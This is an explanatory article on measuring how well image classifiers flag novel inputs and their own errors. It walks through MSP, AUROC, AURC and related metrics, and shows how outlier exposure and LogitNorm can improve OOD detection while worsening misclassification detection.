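# Training classifiers to detect novel inputs and their own errors

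## Two kinds of failure and how their detection is measured

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list set by its training data. A network trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses can answer only "cat", "dog" or "horse", so it can fail in two ways. It can answer "cat" to a photograph of a dog, or it can give any of its three answers to a photograph of a lorry, which belongs to none of those classes. Researchers call an input from one of the training classes in-distribution (ID), and an input from any other class out-of-distribution (OOD) or novel.

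Either failure does much less harm if the network's confidence in the answer is low, because a system built around the network can act on the confident answers and send the rest to a person. Research on misclassification detection tries to get low confidence on the dog labelled "cat", and research on OOD detection tries to get low confidence on the lorry. Progress on one often doesn't carry over to the other, and some training methods that make novel inputs easier to spot make the classifier's own errors harder to spot. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) tested popular methods from both fields on common test sets and found that popular OOD methods could harm misclassification detection. Nearly all the evidence on this trade-off comes from image classifiers, much of it from 2018 to 2024.

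### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, here 0.67, is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and is the usual measure of the network's confidence.

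Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is 0.41 if the true class is the one with probability 0.67, and 1.41 if it is the one with 0.24. The loss on a correctly classified training image never reaches zero, so scaling up the logits always lowers it a little further. Doubling the three logits above raises the MSP from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the predicted class. This helps explain why trained networks tend to give high probabilities even when they are wrong.

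*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the MSP as a simple baseline for both detection tasks. Its network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, misclassified about 5% of the test images, and the average MSP on those errors was 80%. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. The MSP was therefore a poor estimate of the chance of being right, but it ranked inputs fairly well, since errors and novel inputs tended to get lower values than correctly classified inputs.

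Handing doubtful cases to a person mostly requires confidence scores that rank errors below correct predictions. Suppose a hospital has the staff to check a fifth of all scans. It sets a threshold so that the least confident fifth goes to a doctor, and the larger the share of errors in that fifth, the better this works. The scores don't need to be calibrated for the hospital to choose the threshold, so predictions scored 0.9 needn't be right nine times in ten. But the ranking is far from perfect. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) plots the MSP for a small network on CIFAR-10 and shows that the scores of correct and incorrect predictions overlap considerably.

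Many researchers have proposed replacements for the MSP. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a selection of them on six datasets, under image corruption, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. None beat the MSP under all these conditions. The OOD methods did best on novel inputs that plainly differed from the training data, but softmax scores widely outperformed them on corrupted images and unfamiliar subtypes.

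### Correct, misclassified and novel inputs

Every input to a classifier is correctly classified, misclassified or novel. Misclassification detection compares correctly classified inputs with misclassified ones and leaves out novel inputs. The standard out-of-distribution (OOD) test compares novel inputs with all in-distribution (ID) inputs, whether correctly classified or misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel already used this setup in their image experiments, with all test images on the ID side.

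High confidence on misclassified ID inputs therefore improves the result on an OOD benchmark. Suppose a classifier mislabels a dog, an ID input, with a confidence of 0.85 and gives a lorry, a novel input, 0.80. An operator would want the dog's score to fall because the answer is wrong, but the benchmark result gets worse if it drops below the lorry's. Jaeger and colleagues object to this, and to the more general practice of promising to detect a classifier's failures and then measuring something else. They remove misclassified ID inputs before testing on new classes. Kim and colleagues go further and group misclassified and novel inputs together as "unknown", to be separated from correctly classified ones.

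Noise, blur or weather can make photographs of known classes look different from the training images, which is called covariate shift. These images don't form a fourth group, because the classifier was trained on their classes and either classifies each one correctly or misclassifies it. OOD benchmarks have mostly left these images out.

Some novel inputs are harder to detect than others. Kim and colleagues give the example of a classifier for lions and tigers, for which a leopard is near-OOD (it closely resembles the training data) and an automobile is far-OOD (it plainly differs). They count a novel class as near-OOD if it shares a parent category with some training class. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) instead defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD images as those that also look obviously different in style or source.

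### The datasets

Most of the results come from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, and each consists of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its usual version, ImageNet-1K, has a thousand classes.

For novel inputs, researchers mostly borrow other datasets. OpenOOD treats one whole dataset as ID and collects others that share no class with it. The revised edition, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), keeps the OOD images for training, tuning and testing strictly apart, and it puts a dataset from the same source as the ID data into every near-OOD group. CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD set for CIFAR-10, for instance. The novel test sets for the two larger benchmarks, as Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, used them, are these:

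| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories that are in the full ImageNet collection but not in the thousand-class version. NINCO contains 5,879 hand-picked images. Datasets whose class lists seem separate can still contain images of the same classes, so the CIFAR-100 benchmark drops 2,502 near-OOD and 1,305 far-OOD images.

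### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure of ranking quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen input the system should accept scores higher than a randomly chosen input it should reject. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a finite test set, the AUROC is the share of all such pairs ranked in the right order, with ties counting as half.

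Ties between scores can substantially change the measured AUROC. Very confident networks produce logits so far apart that the computer rounds the MSP to exactly 1, which erases the order among those inputs. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Its AUROC for misclassification detection on CIFAR-10 was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers and 0.86 with the default 32-bit numbers. This rounding may explain part of some published improvements over the MSP.

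FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, set so that the system accepts 95% of the inputs it should accept. It is the share of inputs the system should reject that still get through, so lower is better. Because the threshold depends on the lowest-scoring inputs that should be accepted, FPR95 can change a lot when the AUROC barely does.

Both measures require deciding which inputs should be accepted. A misclassification detector should accept correctly classified inputs and reject misclassified ones. An OOD detector should accept all ID inputs, including misclassified ones, and reject novel inputs.

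### Eight inputs before and after a training change

The following invented numbers show how one change can improve OOD detection and damage misclassification detection. A classifier receives eight inputs. It classifies four correctly and misclassifies two, and the last two are novel. Its developers then retrain it to lower its confidence on unfamiliar images, perhaps with outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on unrelated images. In this example, retraining changes the MSP but not the predicted classes.

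| Group | MSP before | MSP after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45 |
| Misclassified | 0.85, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.50 |
| Novel | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.15 |

The AUROC for OOD detection compares each of the six ID inputs with each of the two novel ones, which makes 12 pairs. Before the change, two ID inputs (0.99 and 0.95) score above the novel input at 0.92, and four (0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and the misclassified 0.85) score above the one at 0.80. So 6 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. After the change, all 12 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1.00.

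Misclassification detection pairs each of the four correctly classified inputs with each of the two misclassified ones, which makes 8 pairs. Before, three correct inputs score higher than the error at 0.85 and all four score higher than the error at 0.60. The correct input therefore scores higher in 7 of 8 pairs, or 0.875. After, two correct inputs score higher than the error at 0.70 and three score higher than the error at 0.50, which gives 5 of 8, or 0.625.

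FPR95 changes in the same way. With so few inputs, accepting 95% of the good ones means accepting all of them. In misclassification detection, the threshold that accepts all four correct inputs also accepts one of the two errors before the change (50%) and both afterwards (100%). In OOD detection, the share of novel inputs accepted falls from 100% to zero.

Someone who cares about both kinds of failure might pool the misclassified and novel inputs and compare each correct input with all four, which gives 16 pairs. Before retraining, 12 pairs are in the right order (7 with errors and 5 with novel inputs), for an AUROC of 0.75. After retraining, 13 are (5 with errors and 8 with novel inputs), for an AUROC of 0.81, so the retrained classifier is better by this measure.

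But the pooled figure depends on the ratio of novel to misclassified inputs in the test. It is an average of the AUROC for correct against misclassified inputs (0.875 before, 0.625 after) and the AUROC for correct against novel inputs (0.625 before, 1.00 after), weighted by the number of misclassified and novel inputs. With the same scores but three times as many misclassified inputs, so that there are six errors and two novel inputs, the pooled AUROC is 0.81 before and 0.72 after. The two classifiers have the same pooled AUROC when there are two novel inputs for every three errors. A network with 77% accuracy on CIFAR-100 makes about 2,300 errors on the 10,000 test images, and the CIFAR-10 test set alone adds 10,000 novel inputs, so a pooled score on such a benchmark mostly measures OOD detection. Deployed systems may well see more errors than novel inputs. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues,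 2023) assumes that most inputs in use come from known classes.

### AURC, and what happens when accuracy changes

The answers stayed fixed in the example, but training methods usually change them. This makes it hard to compare two networks' AUROCs for misclassification detection, because each network is tested on its own set of errors.

AUROC can be misleading because it can rise when a network gets worse. Suppose a second network gives the six ID inputs the same scores they had before the change, but gets the input at 0.70 wrong. Its correct inputs now score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, and its errors score 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. All nine pairs are in order, so the AUROC rises from 0.875 to 1.00. The second network is still worse for a user, since it makes one more mistake and its scores are the same.

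The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, is an attempt to fix this. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts. Risk, at a given coverage, is the error rate among the accepted inputs:

risk = misclassified inputs accepted / all inputs accepted

Lower the threshold step by step and coverage rises from near zero to one, while risk usually rises towards the network's ordinary error rate. The AURC is the average risk along the way. For the original network the six steps give risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 and 2/6, which average 0.13. The network with the extra error has 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which average 0.19, so the AURC puts the two in the sensible order. For the retrained network of the worked example the AURC is 0.22. (Papers usually multiply the AURC by 1,000, so these would appear as 131, 192 and 219.)

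Counting accuracy as well as ranking reversed the result of one published comparison. Corbière and colleagues trained a small extra network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. They reported that it ranked predictions better than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the outputs of many runs with random units switched off. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout therefore had the better AURC (lower is better), with 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 and, more narrowly, 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10.

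A drawback of the AURC is that it combines accuracy with how easily errors can be detected. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional network had an AURC of 5.6 and their vision transformer 0.95, an almost sixfold improvement. The AUROC for misclassification detection rose only from 0.937 to 0.949, and most of the gain came from accuracy, which rose from 94.4% to 98.8%. A training method can therefore lower the AURC by reducing the number of errors without making them easier to detect, and one needs the accuracy and the AUROC as well to tell which happened.

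*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, because these errors are in the numerator from the start, when few inputs have been accepted and the denominator is small. In a ranking of six inputs by confidence, one error at the top adds 0.41 to the AURC and one at the bottom adds 0.03. The paper shows that, as a result, the AURC can fail to improve when accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays fixed. Its alternative, the AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, so the same two errors would add 0.17 and 0.03. Switching to the AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the paper's six datasets. Most work on the trade-off still reports the AURC, and small differences in it deserve some suspicion.

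### DS-AURC

The AURC as defined so far covers only ID inputs. It extends to a mixed test if we count every accepted novel input as an error and measure coverage over the ID inputs. With the MSP as the only score, the original network then gets 0.26 on all eight inputs of the example and the retrained one gets 0.22, so retraining seems to help.

Li and colleagues question the assumption that one score has to do both jobs. Their DS-AURC ("double scoring") uses an OOD score and a separate ID confidence score, each with its own threshold, and the system accepts an input only if it clears both. A given coverage can now come from many pairs of thresholds, each with its own risk:

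risk = (misclassified inputs accepted + novel inputs accepted) / all inputs accepted

The DS-AURC takes the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk at each level of coverage and averages those risks. Since the thresholds can be set to ignore either score, the DS-AURC is never worse than the AURC with either score alone.

Adding the second score can reverse which network does better in the example. Suppose an ideal detector gives 1 to every ID input and 0 to every novel one. With the original network, the detector removes the novel inputs, so only the ranking of ID inputs matters and the DS-AURC is 0.13. With the retrained network, the DS-AURC stays at 0.22 because the MSP was already rejecting the novel inputs. Whether retraining is worthwhile despite its worse ranking of errors therefore depends on how good a separate detector is available.

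Real detectors are a long way from the ideal one. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-100 and kept the MSP as the ID score. With the MSP alone, its DS-AURC (times 1,000) was 202 on the near-OOD sets and 368 on the far-OOD sets. The best of the many OOD scores they added lowered these by 3% to 196 and by 15% to 313. The near and far figures aren't comparable with each other, because every accepted novel image counts as an error and the total depends on how many novel images the test includes.

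The DS-AURC is also optimistic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because its thresholds are chosen using the test answers. They also measured the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and gets right. When they tuned thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the novel data and applied them to MNIST, using two scores gave an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 31.9 for the best MNIST thresholds. Using a single score did worse with both the transferred and the best thresholds.

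## Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its labelled images together with images from outside its classes, and the loss penalises confident answers to the outside images. These are easy to collect, because almost any large collection scraped from the web contains millions of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, hoping that low confidence on the collected outliers would carry over to kinds of novel input that the network had not seen in training. It largely does. They didn't test separately whether the confidence score still distinguishes the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, and later comparisons found that it often does so less well than without outlier exposure.

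### The objective

For a classifier with K classes, training minimises the sum of two averages:

loss = average over ID images of [−log p_y] + λ × average over outliers of [−(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_K) / K]

Here p_k is the probability the network gives class k, and y is the true class of the ID image. The first average is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution, which gives 1/K to every class, and the network's output on an outlier. It reaches its lowest value, log K, when the network spreads its probability evenly. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count.

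Zhu and colleagues write the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the constant log K, so training is the same with either version.

Suppose an outlier has the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy with the uniform distribution is 1.41 and its lowest possible value is log 3 = 1.10, so the divergence is 0.31. Doubling the logits raises the divergence to 1.04. For a correctly classified training image with the same logits, doubling them cuts the ordinary loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Minimizing the first term therefore widens the gaps between logits on ID images, while minimizing the second narrows them on outliers.

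Each training step runs a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of outliers, which need no labels, through the network. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the ID images plus λ times the uniform loss on the outliers, and the step adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this total. For an outlier, the derivative of the uniform loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, which is +0.33, −0.09 and −0.24 in the example, so the step lowers the largest logit and raises the other two. For an ID image with the same logits whose true class is the first, the derivatives are −0.33, +0.24 and +0.09, and the step does the opposite. The same weights process both kinds of image, so every correction made for an outlier also changes the output on ID images somewhat.

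Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images. They chose this value early, using artificial outliers such as noise and ID images cut into shuffled tiles, so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible. In most experiments, they trained the network normally, then for ten more passes through the ID data with outliers added. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, minus the images that also appear in CIFAR. The collection's creators later withdrew it because of offensive content. Zhu and colleagues used 300,000 cleaned images instead, and Kim and colleagues used a small version of ImageNet.

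### Gains on novel inputs

OOD detection improved greatly. The averages below give AUROC as a percentage and cover eight sets of novel images per classifier, from random noise to photographs of scenes.

| ID dataset | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, with outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

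With outlier exposure, FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. These figures aren't comparable with most later ones because Hendrycks and colleagues treated novel inputs as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as novel when the threshold catches 95% of novel inputs.

The outliers used in training didn't have to look like the novel inputs in the test. A classifier of house numbers, trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, got better at rejecting icons and emojis, and its false alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their resemblance to the test inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes gave an area under the precision-recall curve (another measure of ranking) of 78.5%, thirty classes gave 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. Using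 images distorted with noise as outliers didn't help, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern. Outlier exposure also helped text classifiers, raising the AUROC of one that sorts newsgroup posts by topic from 82.7% to 97.7%.

Results on novel inputs that closely resembled the training data were uneven. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose from 71.4 to 86.9 when the novel images were house numbers, but only from 75.4 to 75.7 when they came from CIFAR-10. The Places365 scene classifier improved from 63.0 to 86.5 on ImageNet photographs, but only from 61.5 to 63.1 on scene categories missing from its training set. However, the CIFAR-10 classifier improved from 87.9 to 93.3 on CIFAR-100 images, and the Tiny ImageNet classifier, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, improved from 72.8 to 97.9 on images from 800 others.

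Outlier exposure did not seem to reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate was 5.16% after ordinary training and 5.27% after the extra passes with outliers. A network trained with outliers from the start did better on every measure, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred the extra passes only because training from scratch takes longer and sometimes needs more memory.

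They also claimed better calibration, meaning that stated confidence came closer to the actual chance of being right. This is the paper's closest result to detecting the classifier's own errors, but it is only loosely related. The test used equal numbers of ID and novel images and counted every answer to a novel image as wrong. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 5% error rate, novel images therefore outnumbered errors on ID images by about twenty to one. Calibration error fell from 19.4% to 9.3%, but lower confidence on novel images could explain the whole drop.

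### Effect on the classifier's own errors

Zhu and colleagues directly tested how outlier exposure affects misclassification detection. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet110, a WideResNet and a DenseNet) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without outlier exposure, the former at the recommended weight of 0.5. Each figure below is an average over three training runs, with the MSP as the confidence score. Arrows point from the result of ordinary training to the result with outlier exposure. FPR95 again has its usual meaning.

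| Dataset and network | Errors: AUROC | Errors: FPR95 | Novel inputs: AUROC | Novel inputs: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 → 90.02 | 43.33 → 46.89 | 89.85 → 98.04 | 51.69 → 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 → 93.09 | 30.15 → 38.78 | 92.32 → 98.59 | 40.83 → 3.49 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 → 91.44 | 38.64 → 45.86 | 91.55 → 98.20 | 48.60 → 5.25 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 → 83.81 | 65.65 → 71.11 | 74.21 → 86.33 | 81.68 → 59.85 |
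| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 → 86.36 | 56.64 → 62.96 | 77.96 → 90.07 | 77.53 → 49.02 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 → 84.25 | 62.79 → 70.39 | 76.79 → 88.51 | 77.03 → 53.03 |

Outlier exposure improved detection of novel inputs but worsened detection of errors on every measure. The damage on CIFAR-100 is fairly clear, since AUROC for errors fell by one to two points and the standard deviation between runs was at most half a point. On CIFAR-10, the drops for ResNet110 and the WideResNet were 0.11 and 0.05, well inside the variation between runs, and only the DenseNet showed a real fall. Judged by AUROC on CIFAR-10 alone, outlier exposure would seem harmless on two of the three networks.

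FPR95 gives a different answer for the WideResNet, where the share of errors accepted rose from 30% to 39%. The deviations between runs were 2.0 and 2.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole rise. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on the least confident of the correct answers. Zhu and colleagues' plot of average confidence during training shows much lower values on correctly classified images with outlier exposure. A general lowering wouldn't matter for the ranking, but if some correct answers drop much further than others, the threshold has to drop with them and lets more errors in. (Zhu and colleagues put the damage down to excessively tight packing of each class in the network's feature space.)

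The comparison omits the accuracy of the networks trained with outliers. On CIFAR-100 the AURC rose by 16% for ResNet110, 24% for the WideResNet and 32% for the DenseNet, but without the accuracies we can't tell how much of the increase comes from extra errors and how much from worse ranking. If the networks lost accuracy, the increase overstates the damage to the ranking. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that training from scratch with outliers improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, and if that happened here, the ranking got worse by more than the increase suggests.

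Is the trade worth making? A rough calculation for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 starts from its accuracy of 95.9%, which means about 409 errors on 10,000 test images. If outlier exposure left the number of errors unchanged, the rise in FPR95 would let through about 35 more of them. Each novel image, meanwhile, becomes 37 percentage points less likely to get through. The two effects balance at about 95 novel images for every 10,000 known ones, so outlier exposure would pay for itself once novel inputs made up about 1% of the total. On CIFAR-100 the same network makes about 1,920 errors, some 120 more get through, and the balance lies near 4%. (This counts a missed error and a missed novel input as equally bad, and it ignores the slightly different thresholds behind the two FPR95 figures.)

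Those break-even points are low, and they depend heavily on easy novel inputs. The OOD figures in the table average six test sets, all far from CIFAR in content: textures, house numbers and four sets of scenes. One of the scene sets is a resized version of LSUN. Kim and colleagues found that careless resizing had left artificial noise in it, which a detector can pick up regardless of what the picture shows. They cite a well-known detector with a published AUROC of 98.2 on the flawed images. In their own setting, with properly resized images, it scored 51.8, hardly better than guessing.

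### Other comparisons

Kim and colleagues built two benchmarks and got opposite results for outlier exposure. For the smaller one, they trained a ResNet18 on 40 CIFAR-100 classes, two from each parent category, and kept the other 60 as near-OOD inputs. The outliers came from 158 Tiny ImageNet classes, chosen to avoid overlap with CIFAR-100. For the larger benchmark, they trained a ResNet152 on 200 ImageNet classes and used 394 other ImageNet classes as outliers. All figures are averaged over five runs. The AURC in the table is calculated on ID images only and multiplied by 1,000.

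| Benchmark | Accuracy | AURC for errors | AUROC, near-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR, 40 classes | 74.43 → 72.85 | 75.3 → 93.6 | 72.16 → 71.07 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 81.09 → 83.21 | 42.1 → 34.4 | 77.51 → 79.24 |

On the CIFAR benchmark, outlier exposure worked very well for rejecting far-OOD images but did not help with near-OOD ones. AUROC rose from 74.9 to 96.1 against house numbers and from 70.7 to 97.7 against textures, while near-OOD AUROC fell by a point. Kim and colleagues also averaged the network's output over the images of each novel class. For far-OOD classes, the probabilities were generally spread evenly, which is the intended result of the training objective. For near-OOD classes, they were still concentrated on the related training class. If the novel inputs that matter in use are near-OOD, the break-even point above disappears, because there is no gain to offset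 the extra errors.

The AURC for errors rose by 24% on this benchmark, while the error rate rose from 25.6% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 6%. If the confidence scores ranked errors no better than chance, the AURC would equal the error rate e and also rise by 6%. If they ranked errors perfectly, it would equal e + (1 − e) log(1 − e) and rise by about 13%. With an equally good ranking, the extra errors should therefore raise the AURC by roughly 6% to 13%, about half the observed rise at most. So the ranking probably got worse, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests, although the AURC with outliers varied a good deal between runs (93.6 ± 6.1).

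On ImageNet, AURC fell by 18%, but by the same reasoning the higher accuracy alone would lower it by 11% to 22%. Outlier exposure may therefore have reduced the number of errors without improving their ranking. It did no visible harm there, unlike on the CIFAR benchmark. The OOD gains were also small, between 0.6 and 1.8 points of AUROC on the far-OOD sets. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly sensitive to the choice of outliers, which they see as a practical limit because nobody can hand-pick outliers on a large scale. However, their two benchmarks also differ in the network, the image size and the number of training images, so the choice of outliers is only one possible explanation for the different results.

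A related method did worse on both accuracy and error detection. It fine-tunes a trained classifier to give outliers a higher energy, a score computed from all the logits, than ID images. On the CIFAR benchmark, accuracy dropped by 5.5 points and the AURC for errors more than doubled, to 162. On ImageNet, accuracy barely changed, but the AURC rose from 42 to 74. Part of the increase in AURC comes from using the energy as the confidence score rather than from training on outliers.

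Kim and colleagues concluded that each method they tried succeeded only on a particular type of unknown. Even so, a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five ordinary networks and uses no outliers, had the best overall result on both benchmarks. On the pooled test, which counts errors and novel inputs together, its AURC on the CIFAR benchmark was 732 (lower is better), compared with 740 for outlier exposure and 773 for a single ordinary network. For errors alone, its AURC was 47, compared with 94 for outlier exposure. The ensemble takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network.

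Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*. They split the usual OOD test into parts, measuring separately how well a classifier distinguishes correctly classified from novel inputs, correctly classified from misclassified inputs, and misclassified from novel inputs. Outlier exposure improved the first, but on the second it was comparable with ordinary training or worse. They trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, with the 300,000 random images as outliers and Tiny ImageNet as the novel test data. Accuracy was 73.3% without outliers and 73.5% with them, so the doubt about accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' comparison does not apply here.

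The pooled AUROC, which compares correct inputs with errors and novel inputs together, still rose from 84.9 to 88.8. It depends mostly on the novel images, because the test contained 10,000 of them and only about 2,650 errors. If the AUROC for correct inputs against errors had stayed at 85.7, the AUROC for correct against novel inputs would have had to rise from 84.7 to about 89.6 for the pooled AUROC to reach 88.8. A rise of that size is easily possible, and it would have increased the pooled AUROC even if the AUROC on errors had fallen several points.

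The score on the standard OOD test rose much more, from 75.6 to 84.4. With ordinary training, the MSP hardly separated misclassified images from novel ones. The AUROC between these two groups was 50.6, where 50 is chance. Cen and colleagues point out that the false alarms in an OOD test therefore tend to be the classifier's own errors. If we again assume that the ranking of errors didn't change, we can estimate from the published scores that outlier exposure raised the AUROC between misclassified and novel images to about 70. This accounts for roughly half of the improvement on the OOD test, and that half doesn't help someone who wants to reject both groups.

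Pretraining, in which the network starts from weights already trained on a large image collection, did better than outlier exposure in the same experiments. It improved detection of errors as well as novel inputs. A pretrained network without outliers reached 86.4% accuracy, a pooled AUROC of 90.5 and an OOD AUROC of 85.9, all higher than for the network trained from scratch with outliers. Adding outlier exposure to the pretrained network raised its OOD AUROC to 90.7 but lowered its accuracy by one point.

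Outlier exposure may reduce accuracy more on images that look different from the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that it cut accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. The comparisons above could not show this drop because they measured accuracy on ordinary test images. A classifier should still recognize a dog in a blurred photograph, but a network trained to assign equal probability to every class on unfamiliar images may treat the photograph as an outlier.

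Zhu and colleagues' remedy replaces the uniform target with an extra reject class. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control* (Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019), an earlier remedy, keeps the uniform target and adds a penalty on the squared difference between the network's accuracy on its training images and its average MSP on them. This counters the general loss of confidence on known classes, but it only constrains an average, and the ranking of errors doesn't depend on the average. A network that is right on 80% of its training images and gives every image an MSP of 0.80 incurs no penalty, yet ranks its errors no better than chance. Networks also tend to get nearly all their training images right, so in practice the penalty pulls the average towards one, and nothing in it prevents the MSP of errors from rising along with that of correct answers. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues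 included the method in their comparisons, so they didn't measure its effect on the ranking of errors.

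## Logit normalisation and label smoothing

Logit normalisation (LogitNorm) changes the loss to improve OOD detection, and label smoothing changes the training labels, usually to improve accuracy. Both make the classifier's own errors harder to detect, in some tests by much more than outlier exposure does. Both methods train on ID images alone, so training can damage the ranking of errors even without outliers.

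### The LogitNorm loss

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, attribute overconfidence to the growth of the logits during ordinary training. They treat the logits of an image as a vector f, whose length ‖f‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. The direction of f determines which class the network predicts, and for a given direction the length determines how confident it is. As the vectors for ID images get longer, the vectors for novel images do too.

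LogitNorm divides the logits by their length, and by a fixed temperature τ, before computing the cross-entropy:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / (exp(f_1 / (τ‖f‖)) + … + exp(f_K / (τ‖f‖))) ]

The logits 2, 1 and 0 have a length of 2.24. Dividing them by this length, with τ = 1, gives 0.89, 0.45 and 0. The resulting probabilities are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and the loss is 0.72 if the first class is the true one. Doubling the logits doubles the length too, so the loss stays at 0.72, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would fall. Training can therefore lower the loss only by turning the logit vector towards the true class.

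Fixing the length also keeps the loss above zero. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss is at least log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2/τ)), which is 0.80 for ten classes and τ = 1. Such a high lower bound makes training difficult, so they use small temperatures. For CIFAR-10 they chose τ = 0.04, which makes the bound practically zero.

LogitNorm divides the logits by their length only in training. At test time the MSP is computed from the raw logits, so it depends on their length again, and the length is informative even though the loss doesn't depend on it. In a WideResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10, the average length was 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for house numbers. With LogitNorm the lengths were 1.48 and 0.49. When Wei and colleagues instead added a penalty on the length to the ordinary loss, the vectors were also short, at 1.90 and 1.74, but FPR95 on novel inputs worsened from 49.5% to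 57.6%.

LogitNorm reduced average FPR95 over six sets of novel images from 49.5% to 15.7%, and from 79.8% to 58.5% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The CIFAR-100 improvement was uneven, with FPR95 falling from 68% to 14% on one set of scenes but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on Places365. On three CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary training.

### Effect of LogitNorm on errors

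Jaeger and colleagues count four separate fields in failure detection research, each with its own metrics and baselines. That may be why LogitNorm's drawback took a while to appear. Wei and colleagues measured OOD detection, calibration and accuracy, and LogitNorm did well on all three after its confidence was rescaled. In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues then tested it on misclassification detection, with the same three networks they had used for outlier exposure. Arrows again point from ordinary training to LogitNorm.

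| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Errors: AUROC | Errors: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.30 → 92.64 | 90.13 → 88.82 | 43.33 → 56.27 |
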